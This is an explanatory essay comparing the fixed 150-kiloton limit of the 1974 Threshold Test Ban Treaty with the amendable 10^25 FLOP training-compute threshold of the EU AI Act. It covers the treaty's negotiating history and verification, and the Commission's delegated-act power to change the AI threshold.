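# Fixed Treaty Numbers and Amendable Thresholds: The 150-Kiloton Test Limit and AI Training Compute

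## What does each number do, and what makes a number fixed or amendable?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), a 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The AI Act, a European Union law in force since August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose AI models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The two governments have never changed the 150-kiloton limit, and neither can do so alone. The EU's legislators gave a regulator, the European Commission, the power to change the 10^25 threshold and instructed it to do so as the technology develops.

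Anyone who writes a number into a law has to decide how hard it should be to change. If it is very hard, everybody can rely on the number, but it can stay in force long after it has stopped serving its purpose. If it is easy, the number can be updated as circumstances change, but companies and governments then have a reason to pressure whoever can change it.

### Yield and the 150-kiloton limit

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, or about 4.2 trillion joules using the conversion in Memorial University's *Hiroshima & Nagasaki explosions, August 1945*.

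The 150-kiloton treaty limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and a hundredth that of Castle Bravo, the largest American test, which released 15,000 kilotons in 1954. In *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, Malik (1985) gives a best estimate of 15 kilotons for Hiroshima, with an error of at most 20 percent. The fireball and radiochemical data used to determine the Nagasaki yield do not exist for Hiroshima, so he compared heat and blast effects in the two cities, reanalysed pressure readings from canisters dropped by parachute, and studied the traces left by radiation. No limit on the size of tests existed before the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017).

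Each party to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (TTBT, 1974) undertakes in Article I "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so testing continued underground. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the TTBT on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. It does not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, which the parties agreed to handle separately.

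### Training compute and the 10^25 figure

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The standard unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, like kilometres per hour.

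Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest possible example. One Nvidia A100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If it ran at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20. Real training runs use thousands of chips and never reach full speed, so the formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has a term for that:

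training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 A100 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations after about 74 days. The same number of newer H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would also run at half speed and take a little over three weeks. Faster hardware reaches the same total in less time.

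A developer can also estimate training compute without looking at any hardware. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads in training). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of this size cost about $7 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic rental price and counting only the chips for the final run.

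Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

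The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can use the notification to argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite its compute. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25.

### A cap and a trigger

People call both numbers thresholds. The Ford administration's account of the test treaties, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, used the word for the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty's common name still includes it. But the 150-kiloton limit is a cap that forbids larger tests, while the 10^25 figure is a trigger above which training remains lawful but carries extra duties. A company doesn't break EU law merely by training a model with 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

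This matters because somebody will get the number wrong, and what happens next depends on which sort of number it is.

If the 10^25 threshold is too low, developers of harmless models spend money on evaluations and notifications, and Commission staff spend time reading them, until somebody makes the case for an exemption. If it is too high, a dangerous model may reach the market without the extra scrutiny, unless the Commission notices it and uses its power of designation. The duties amount to somewhat more than paperwork, since they include security measures, and the fines for ignoring them run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Still, crossing the threshold does not by itself prevent a model from being built or sold, and the Act provides a way to correct a mistake in either direction.

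An error in a trigger leads to misspent money and attention, but an error in a cap stops the activity or lets it proceed. If 150 kilotons is too low, a government that believes it needs a 200-kiloton test to check a weapon cannot lawfully hold one, however good its reasons. The treaty has no procedure for showing that a particular large explosion was harmless. If the cap is too high, a 140-kiloton test is still lawful, however much the other side dislikes it.

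Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the requirements based on it should be. They consider compute a crude measure. It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with the danger it poses, and each of these correlations is loose. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely, and that the results of more precise tests should mostly determine what happens to those models afterwards. The AI Act follows that advice fairly closely. Yield is a far better candidate for a flat ban, because the treaty restricts the size of the explosion itself.

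Because the test limit is a cap and the compute threshold triggers a notification, comparing them does not isolate the effect of making a number hard to change. A regulator can tolerate an outdated trigger for a while, but nobody could tolerate a badly wrong cap for as long. However, a government that has accepted a ban wants to know that the other side cannot quietly loosen it, while a company filing a notification has much less at stake in whether the number is permanent.

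### From fixed to amendable

A fixed figure is a number that can be changed only by repeating the procedure that set it. An amendable threshold is a number that a designated body, the updating body, may change without a new treaty or statute. The difference is one of degree, and four actual numbers show how widely the difficulty of changing a number can vary.

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit is hard to change. The TTBT allows the parties to consult about amendments, but it gives no committee or official the power to make one, so a new number requires the consent of both governments.

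A number in an ordinary statute is also fixed, but less firmly than one in a treaty. Changing it is slow, but no foreign government has to agree. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, imposes duties only on developers whose models pass a compute threshold, with heavier duties for those that also earn more than $500 million a year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on redefining who the law covers, but only the Legislature can act on that advice. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) likewise state that if smaller developers or models behind the frontier become dangerous, "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

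The EU's 10^25 is amendable. It appears in the text of the Act, just as California's number appears in a statute, but under Article 51(3) the Commission amends it by delegated act. A delegated act is a legal measure by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law under a power granted by that law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. In California, by contrast, the number changes only if legislators act.

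Figures in non-binding guidelines are among the easiest to change. The AI Act does not say how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission supplied a figure in its 2025 guidelines of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. It had proposed a different value in a public consultation that spring, but changed it by July after deciding that some of the small models behind the proposal were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The change shows how little procedure is required, but because it was made to a draft, it does not show how often the Commission will revise the final figure. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever it sees the need.

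A number that is this easy to change also binds less. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 may count if it is versatile enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can say with authority what the Act means. Developers will still watch the figure closely, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

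An indexed threshold changes by a formula written in advance, with no new decision. Heim and Koessler give the example of a compute threshold that stays at one tenth of the largest training run to date. Such a threshold is hard to place on the scale because the number moves without any effort, but changing the formula is as hard as changing the treaty, statute or guideline that contains it. None of the four figures above is indexed.

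A regulator can also change which models a threshold covers without changing the number. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25, but the rules for what compute counts toward it are mostly in the annex to the Commission's guidelines. If a developer has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the large one does not count toward the small model's total. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does. If it started counting the large model's compute, some distilled models would immediately exceed the threshold.

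Experts also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because the later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total when they wrote in 2024. The Act's recitals include those later stages. The 10^25 figure is therefore somewhat less fixed than its place in a statute suggests, because part of its meaning is easy to change.

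### A constant unit and a changing one

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so unless the 150-kiloton limit is amended, it will keep forbidding the same explosions it forbade in 1976. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but AI regulators care about how capable a model developers can get from a given number of operations. That improves every year as researchers find better training methods and model designs, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Work done after pre-training adds to it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If the 10^25 threshold stays the same, the models it covers become more capable each year, and models just under it become as capable as those that were once well above it. Leaving the number alone is therefore a policy choice in the AI case, and it is not obvious which way a regulator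 should move it. The growing power of small models is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of modest developers who can reach it is a reason to raise it.

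## How was the 150-kiloton limit set, and why has it never been revised?

American officials proposed the 150-kiloton limit, and Leonid Brezhnev accepted it in Moscow a few days before he and Richard Nixon signed the treaty. The people involved agree on this, but disagree about whether an earlier figure was raised or lowered to 150, and about who changed it. Declassified American documents from 1974 settle part of the dispute.

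### What the participants remembered

Edward Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives the least dramatic account. Ifft was deputy to Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador in Moscow, who led the US team through five weeks of talks. Both delegations avoided naming a number first. It gradually became clear that Washington would accept a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, though some of Ifft's colleagues wanted a higher one. Near the end, Stoessel asked each member of the team for a recommendation. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a lower number and the Defense Department a higher one. Nobody seems to know what Stoessel then told Washington. Large tests in Nevada were also shaking buildings in Las Vegas, which was a practical reason not to set the limit very high.

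Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry, remembered a finished treaty on official paper with a blank space for the number. He was not in the room when the leaders filled it in, but heard the story ten years later at an American embassy reception from William Hyland, who had worked for Henry Kissinger. In Hyland's version, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought far too high. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then agreed on 200. Kissinger decided that even 200 was a little too high, so Nixon proposed 150 to Brezhnev, who discussed it with his colleagues in another room and came back to accept. Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen.

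General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then built American warheads, recalled in an oral history a proposal for a 50-kiloton limit. He asked the weapons laboratories to study it, and they concluded that it would seriously hamper new designs. Their argument was as much economic as technical. Free testing might let designers halve the weight of a warhead, and a lighter warhead needs a smaller, cheaper missile. Graves credited this work with raising the proposed limit to 150 kilotons. If he was right, the laboratories that the cap was supposed to constrain had a large say in setting it.

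So one man remembered a range around 150, another a descent from 600, and the third a climb from 50.

### What American officials wrote down in 1974

In March, before Kissinger's trip to Moscow, his advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt sent him a set of options in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They defined each limit by seismic magnitude, the strength of the tremor that distant instruments pick up. A limit at magnitude 5.75 would allow explosions of about 140 kilotons in hard rock like that of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. A limit at 4.5 would allow 5 kilotons in hard rock and up to 50 in soft rock, and a limit at 4.0 would allow between 2 and 20. The advisers recommended that Kissinger suggest either no figure or the highest one. They called the whole idea "essentially a cosmetic agreement" and wrote that the highest limit would be "an international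 laughing matter" unless the two countries also committed to lowering it over time, as Japan had proposed.

Graves may have remembered the 50 kilotons in that memo, but that figure was one option on a list, and by June the official American position was well above it. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) relayed Nixon's decision that the threshold "must be at least 100 KT".

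That month the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission suggested their own limit of magnitude 5.8, with an annual quota of five tests, according to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023). By the March memo's figures for hard rock, magnitude 5.8 corresponds to roughly 160 kilotons, very close to the final number. But the United States tested in softer ground, which absorbs more of the shock, so a considerably bigger explosion there can produce the same tremor. Hyland's 600 kilotons may have been somebody's estimate of what such a limit would permit in Nevada, but this is a guess.

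This difference between rocks is a good reason to write the limit in kilotons. The same limit on seismic magnitude for both countries would have allowed the Americans larger explosions. The US government concluded that a limit on yield was better, provided the Soviets supplied enough geological information to calculate an explosion's yield from its tremor, and the Soviets agreed to supply it.

The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* show that by 20 June the government wanted a limit of at least 100 kilotons and had, as Kissinger told Nixon, "set it for now at 150". Kissinger said the figure couldn't be much higher because estimates of yield from a distance could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two, which would make a limit as high as 500 essentially meaningless. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, saw no great difference for the United States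 between 75 and 150, and thought a lower limit might even be to its advantage, because the Soviets had concentrated on large warheads. Graves's laboratories may have been alarmed by 50 kilotons, but Schlesinger does not seem to have pushed for 150.

The summit began a week later. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the decisive meeting, Kissinger reports that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons that morning. Brezhnev complains that the Americans have refused a complete ban, then accepts 150 as "a big concession on our part". Gromyko's only comment on the number is to add the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev leaves it out. The memorandum does not record anyone mentioning 200, leaving the room to confer, or being told by Kosygin to sit down.

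That isn't enough to dismiss Hyland's story. He attended this meeting, and the two sides had already discussed the ban twice at the summit, once between the leaders and once between Kissinger and Gromyko. The argument over 200 could have happened in either conversation. Brezhnev's remark about a concession also suggests that the Soviets had hoped for a higher limit. But Kissinger had given Nixon the figure of 150 in Washington a week earlier, so it was not a last-minute change on his part in Moscow.

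Ifft's version fits the documents best. The Americans started from a minimum of 100 kilotons and by 20 June had settled on 150, which became the limit. The reasons for staying above 100 had to do with weapons development, and those for staying well below 500 had to do with monitoring. None of the officials gave a technical reason for choosing 150, a round number in the acceptable range, over, say, 130 or 180.

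### The quota that became a promise

Timerbaev recalled that the Soviet weapons ministry and the Defence Ministry wanted a graded allowance rather than a single limit: one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The Soviet delegation never pressed the idea. The Americans would not discuss specific numbers, and so many steps would have required closer monitoring than Moscow was willing to accept. It would also have been hard to explain to other countries why a treaty limiting large tests allowed megaton explosions.

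Moscow proposed a simpler quota, which the Americans nicknamed the "sandwich". It would have allowed unlimited tests below about 5 to 10 kilotons and a fixed number between that level and a ceiling. Kissinger rejected it at the June meeting, arguing that a country could set off several devices together, so nobody could verify the count. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, worried that once a figure of around 5 kilotons appeared in the agreement, people would press to lower the whole limit to it. Nixon and the deputy defense secretary both admitted during the discussion that they hadn't understood whether the quota applied above or below the threshold.

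At the summit Brezhnev dropped the quota and suggested a clause committing each side to "a minimum of tests". Kissinger accepted at once. The clause barely constrained the Americans, since each government could decide for itself how many tests it needed. The United States went on testing about 20 times a year.

### Articles I and V

The bargaining at that meeting explains most of Article I. The first paragraph sets the cap, and the second contains the promise to hold tests to a minimum. In the third, the parties agree to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests. Brezhnev had wanted a deadline of four or five years for ending them. The article has no deadline because Nixon argued that a date would be unrealistic and might become an excuse to delay until then.

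Article V, as printed by the Ford White House in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, gives the treaty a five-year term, which renews for further five-year terms unless one party gives notice at least six months before a term ends. Before the first term ends, the parties may consult about the treaty and "introduce possible amendments". Either party may withdraw at any time on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must state what those events are.

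A government that dislikes the number must therefore either persuade the other side to change it or leave the treaty. If the United States had wanted to hold a 200-kiloton test in 1995, it couldn't have raised the limit by itself. Without Russia's agreement, it could only have ended the treaty, which would have allowed Russia to test at 200 kilotons too, or at 2,000, and most objections to a cap aren't strong enough to justify that.

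The two governments can lower the limit in practice without amending the treaty, because a cap permits smaller tests. If both want a limit of 10 kilotons, they can stop testing above that. They need an amendment only to make the lower limit binding. Without one, the number in Article I would stay the same even if both governments had stopped larger tests.

A companion treaty made the limit even harder to change. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals, and the 1974 treaty did not cover them. Many in Congress saw this as a loophole, since an explosion that digs a canal can also serve as a weapon test. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, September 1974) reports considerable opposition to the treaty on those grounds, and near-agreement among officials that peaceful explosions should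 not exceed 150 kilotons either.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual explosion outside the test sites. Neither party may end the 1976 treaty while the 1974 treaty remains in force. Changing the limit would therefore have meant amending both treaties, or accepting that an explosion could be illegal at a test site but legal elsewhere.

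### The number stayed and the measuring changed

Under the treaty, the cap would apply to both sides from 31 March 1976. Nixon had wanted it to start no earlier than January 1976, and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for July. Schlesinger told the June meeting that the commission would use the delay to concentrate on tests above the threshold, and Graves recalled winning extra money for them. He thought the programme was a success overall, though its managers had trouble completing it.

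When the date arrived, neither country had ratified the treaty. Each said in 1976 that it would observe the limit anyway, and this arrangement lasted more than fourteen years. Seismologists needed data about rock, water and past explosions to estimate yields. The negotiators had worked out a detailed exchange of this data, but it would take place only when the two governments ratified the treaty. As Ifft points out, they accepted the limit without the means of checking it.

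Accusations of Soviet cheating soon appeared in American newspapers. Scientists couldn't refute them, because the margin of error was so wide that the same recording could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. Estimates varied partly because American and British seismologists used different methods. The Soviet site had harder rock than Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger tremor there. The British corrected for this more effectively and arrived at lower yields. After years of dispute, the Americans accepted the British estimates.

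The limit did not change during this dispute, but the revised method changed which tests the Americans considered violations. A Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit under one calculation and comply with it under another. The European Commission's rules on what compute counts can similarly affect which models exceed the 10^25 threshold.

Because bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, the two sides also agreed from the start that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though they would be a reason to consult. A government could therefore claim that the limit applied to the planned yield rather than the actual one. Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told the agencies that the United States would draw no distinction between planned and actual yields. Ifft believes that we still do not know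 whether the Soviet Union ever broke the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

In 1986 Ronald Reagan, under pressure from Mikhail Gorbachev to agree to a complete ban, offered to negotiate step-by-step limits on testing if the two countries first fixed the verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. Gorbachev agreed. In 1988, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, using cables in a hole close to each bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, and monitors can work out the yield from the wave's speed near the explosion instead of relying only on distant tremors.

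The protocol that followed allowed each side to take this kind of measurement at any test above 50 kilotons and to conduct on-site inspections at tests above 35 kilotons. It also required notice of every test. The negotiators had replaced nearly all of the treaty's verification provisions but left the 150-kiloton limit unchanged. Both countries ratified the treaty, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

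The new rules almost immediately had no tests to apply to, because Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in 1991 and the United States held its last test in 1992. Soviet inspectors, and their Russian successors, monitored two American tests under the protocol, but American inspectors never monitored a Soviet one. Negotiators then agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of any size.

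### Attempts to lower it

The duty in Article I to keep negotiating was never wholly ignored, but for a long time it produced little. Jimmy Carter opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete test ban. The American military opposed a ban from the beginning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records their advice in March 1977 that a ban was not then in the country's interest. Reagan cancelled the talks.

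That left room for a compromise between 150 kilotons and zero. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for any American test above 1 kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union observed the same limit and cooperated in setting up seismic stations on its territory. Negotiators from the House and Senate later dropped the provision. The House passed it again in May 1987, and senators from both parties introduced a version that would also have allowed a few tests of up to 15 kilotons. None of these proposals became a lasting limit, and the United States kept testing under the 150-kiloton cap until 1992.

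The proposal was an attempt to lower the limit in practice without amending the treaty. Congress would have cut off funding on the condition that the Soviets showed the same restraint.

von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, made the technical case for it. Opponents of test bans had long argued that small explosions were too easy to hide. By the mid-1980s, experts broadly agreed that 25 to 30 well-placed stations in each country could detect even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons, and some thought they could get below one. Opponents had also argued that the United States needed tests to make sure that its existing weapons still worked. Between 1970 and 1985, however, only eight American tests had served to correct defects in weapons already in service. Even with a similar number to diagnose problems, that came to about one test a year out of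 20. So one test a year of between 5 and 15 kilotons would be enough, and all the others could stay below 1 kiloton. Harold Brown, who had been Carter's defense secretary and before that the head of a weapons laboratory, said in 1987 that he could support something similar.

This answers the argument about reliability fairly well, but the two camps mainly disagreed about whether to develop new weapons, which better seismology could not settle. Most tests served that purpose. C. Paul Robinson of the Los Alamos laboratory told Congress in 1985 that the United States would need new warheads to threaten buried command posts and mobile missiles, and that it could not develop them without testing. A 1-kiloton limit would have prevented most such work. Its supporters wanted it for that reason, because they believed that weapons designed to destroy the other side's missiles gave both sides a reason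 to strike first.

Robinson went on to lead the American team that renegotiated the treaty's verification while leaving its limit alone.

By then, opponents of a lower limit were also using the existing one to support their position. Twelve years after Nixon's officials had accepted 150 kilotons as a restriction, a Reagan administration spokesman defended continued testing "as permitted by existing treaties".

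No large group ever wanted a middle figure for its own sake. Ifft writes that the treaty had no real constituency in the United States, because supporters of testing feared it would lead to a complete ban and many supporters of arms control feared it would delay one. A limit of 1 or 10 kilotons had the same problem, since many of those who would vote for it really wanted a complete ban, and those who wanted to keep testing knew this.

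### Did 150 kilotons go out of date?

The cap ruled out tests of a size that both countries had been conducting. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He counts at least 13 American ones, but that total includes the very large Cannikin test in Alaska, which took place earlier, in 1971. The counts are also somewhat higher than they would have been without a treaty, because the Americans, at least, were hurrying to finish large tests before the deadline.

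Afterwards, the laboratories tested right up to the limit. In a chart of American tests from 1980 to 1984, von Hippel and his co-authors find one cluster between 5 and 15 kilotons and another at higher yields, which they attribute to the treaty. The designers probably had a use for larger explosions, since they bunched tests under the limit.

The test limit did not stop the United States from building weapons with higher yields. Three American designs that went into production in the 1980s have yields well above 150 kilotons by the usual public estimates: about 1,200 for the B83 bomb, 300 for the W87 warhead on the MX missile, and 450 to 500 for the W88 warhead on the Trident II submarine missile. The United States could not lawfully have tested any of them at full yield after March 1976.

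Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted this in March 1974, when they told Kissinger that a threshold would "inhibit, but not prevent" improvements to larger weapons, because designers could test some of them at reduced yield. For these three weapons, the laboratories must have relied on some combination of reduced-yield tests, calculation and what they had learned from older designs. It is hard to judge from outside how much confidence they lost by never testing the weapons at full yield, but the government was confident enough to deploy all three.

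The Ford White House had told the public in 1976 that the treaty would make the two countries' new warheads significantly less powerful than they might otherwise be. Perhaps the B83 would have been bigger without the treaty, but most readers of that statement would not have expected a new bomb of more than a megaton seven years later.

The treaty still forbids the same explosions, but in practice the limit constrained what designers could build less as they became better at extrapolating from partial tests just under it. AI developers have done something comparable, on a much larger scale, by getting more capability out of each operation.

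Military needs were also shifting away from large warheads. Schlesinger told Nixon in June 1974 that the explosive no longer limited weapons development, and that accuracy and the design of the re-entry vehicle (the part of the missile that carries the warhead down through the atmosphere) mattered more. A more accurate missile needs a smaller warhead, so the cap became less restrictive over time. By contrast, a compute threshold restricts a company more as its models keep growing past it.

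### Why it lasted

The 150-kiloton limit lasted partly because it was credible, partly because it was loose, and partly because later events made it obsolete. These reasons explain different periods.

Two hostile governments kept to an unratified limit for more than fourteen years, or at least close enough that nobody could prove otherwise. This is some evidence that a limit is more credible when neither side can adjust it alone. But Washington suspected Moscow of cheating for much of that time, so trust in Soviet compliance does not explain why the Americans left the limit at 150 kilotons. It seems more likely that both sides observed the limit because they could tolerate it.

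Neither government tried to raise the limit because it was already loose. Kissinger's advisers had thought that a limit of this size would make the ban cosmetic, the defense secretary could have accepted half the figure, and Nixon told the June meeting that he "never thought that a test ban was any damn good". In public, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his return from Moscow, Nixon said that the treaty significantly extended earlier steps towards limiting tests. The cap did constrain the laboratories somewhat, as the clustering of tests suggests, but it did not stop the weapons that the American government most wanted.

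Attempts to lower the limit failed because the Reagan administration wanted to go on developing warheads, and because many on the other side were holding out for a complete ban. The limit's looseness doesn't explain why it never came down, since a loose limit should, if anything, prompt attempts to tighten it.

The 150-kiloton limit lost its practical importance only after 1991. Neither country has held a nuclear test since the early 1990s, so there has been little reason to argue about whether the limit should be 150 kilotons or 100. The limit has had no tests to restrict for more than half of its life, so its survival over that period is weak evidence that anyone chose the number well.

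I think this history is weak support for fixed numbers in general, because the 150-kiloton limit survived mostly because it required little of the two governments at first and nothing challenged it later. A better, narrower argument for the limit is that a fixed cap with some slack gave the governments a basic point of agreement, so they could rebuild the verification, and later stop testing altogether, without renegotiating the number.

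### The treaty today

Russia has taken the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, which has run in five-year terms since December 1990. The seventh term ended on 11 December 2025. Unless either government gave notice before the middle of June 2025 to end the treaty, it renewed automatically and now runs until December 2030.

The 1996 test ban that was supposed to replace the 150-kiloton limit has never entered into force. The United States signed it but has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in November 2023. On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin responded by asking officials for proposals on whether Russia should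 begin preparing for tests.

An underground test of 150 kilotons or less would not breach the 1974 limit, regardless of its effect on the 1996 treaty. But it would put the verification protocol back into use. The country holding the test would have to announce it in advance, and if the test was above 50 kilotons, the other country would have the right to measure the yield on site. Ifft, writing early in Barack Obama's presidency, doubted that either country had the equipment and trained inspectors to do this at short notice, and neither has had a real test to practise on since.

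## Who can change an AI compute threshold, and have they done so?

The European Commission has had the power to change the EU's 10^25 threshold since August 2024 and, as far as the public record shows, had not used it by late November 2026. The US Commerce Department had a similar power over a US threshold for less than fifteen months and lost it before finishing its first rule.

### What the legislators asked the Commission to do

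Most of the AI Act can change only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on an amending law. The European Commission (2025) names a few exceptions, including the list of high-risk uses of AI and the compute threshold. The Commission must review the high-risk list every year for needed changes, but the legislators set no yearly review for the threshold.

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This wording obliges the Commission to act but lets it decide when an amendment is necessary. The article sets no date, review interval or test of necessity.

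EU courts can enforce such a duty more easily when it has a deadline. A 2012 law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and germs) gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can choose its own timing for a delegated act if the underlying law sets no deadline. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that a change had become necessary. The Commission could answer that it was still studying the question, and would probably win.

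The legislators also didn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. They gave two examples of developments that could justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and these can justify changes in opposite directions. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission wrote that it could adjust the value, add thresholds, or do both.

### From a draft to a new number

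The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure for every delegated act under the AI Act, including one that would raise the threshold to 10^26. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the delegated act, it must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously, which starts a three-month period for objections. Either institution can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

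An act that the Commission adopted and notified on 1 February 2027 would therefore take effect around the start of May, or the start of August if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. It could take effect sooner if both told the Commission early that they would not object.

Parliament and the Council can reject the act but cannot edit it. Parliament needs 361 votes to object, a majority of all 720 members rather than of those present. The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning a large majority of governments that also represent most of the EU's population, so two or three big countries could not block a new threshold by themselves.

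The wait for objections also gives developers some notice. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, puts a typical large training run at two to six months. An objection period of three to six months therefore covers roughly one run. The study advises regulators to publish their expectations in advance, so that a company doesn't find halfway through a run that the rules have changed. Notice matters much more when the Commission lowers the threshold than when it raises it, because developers don't need time to prepare for fewer duties.

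The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the term ends. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the start of May 2029.

Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but this does not undo changes the Commission has already made. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would be fixed at 10^26, and only an amending law could change it. Parliament therefore has to object within the three or six months if it wants to block a particular number.

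### Could a court strike a new threshold down?

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators may let the Commission amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. If the compute threshold is an essential element, they could not lawfully have given the Commission the power to amend it, even though they did so explicitly.

In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as weighing conflicting interests. Rules that seriously interfere with fundamental rights can also require the legislature's involvement.

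The closest precedent for the compute threshold is a dispute about car exhausts, because it also concerned a number. EU legislators had limited the nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced a road test in 2016, it let cars emit 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) at first and 1.5 times later. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the General Court agreed with them that the limit was an essential element of the legislation, which the Commission had no power to change. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, which left open whether such a number is essential.

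A company challenging a new compute threshold could use the cities' argument. The threshold largely determines who bears the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, and choosing it means weighing safety against cost. Erben and colleagues more or less concede that this involves weighing conflicting interests. They write that questions such as which models to cover are hard to answer from science alone, and that setting the number means balancing the law's aims, the regulator's resources and the cost to developers.

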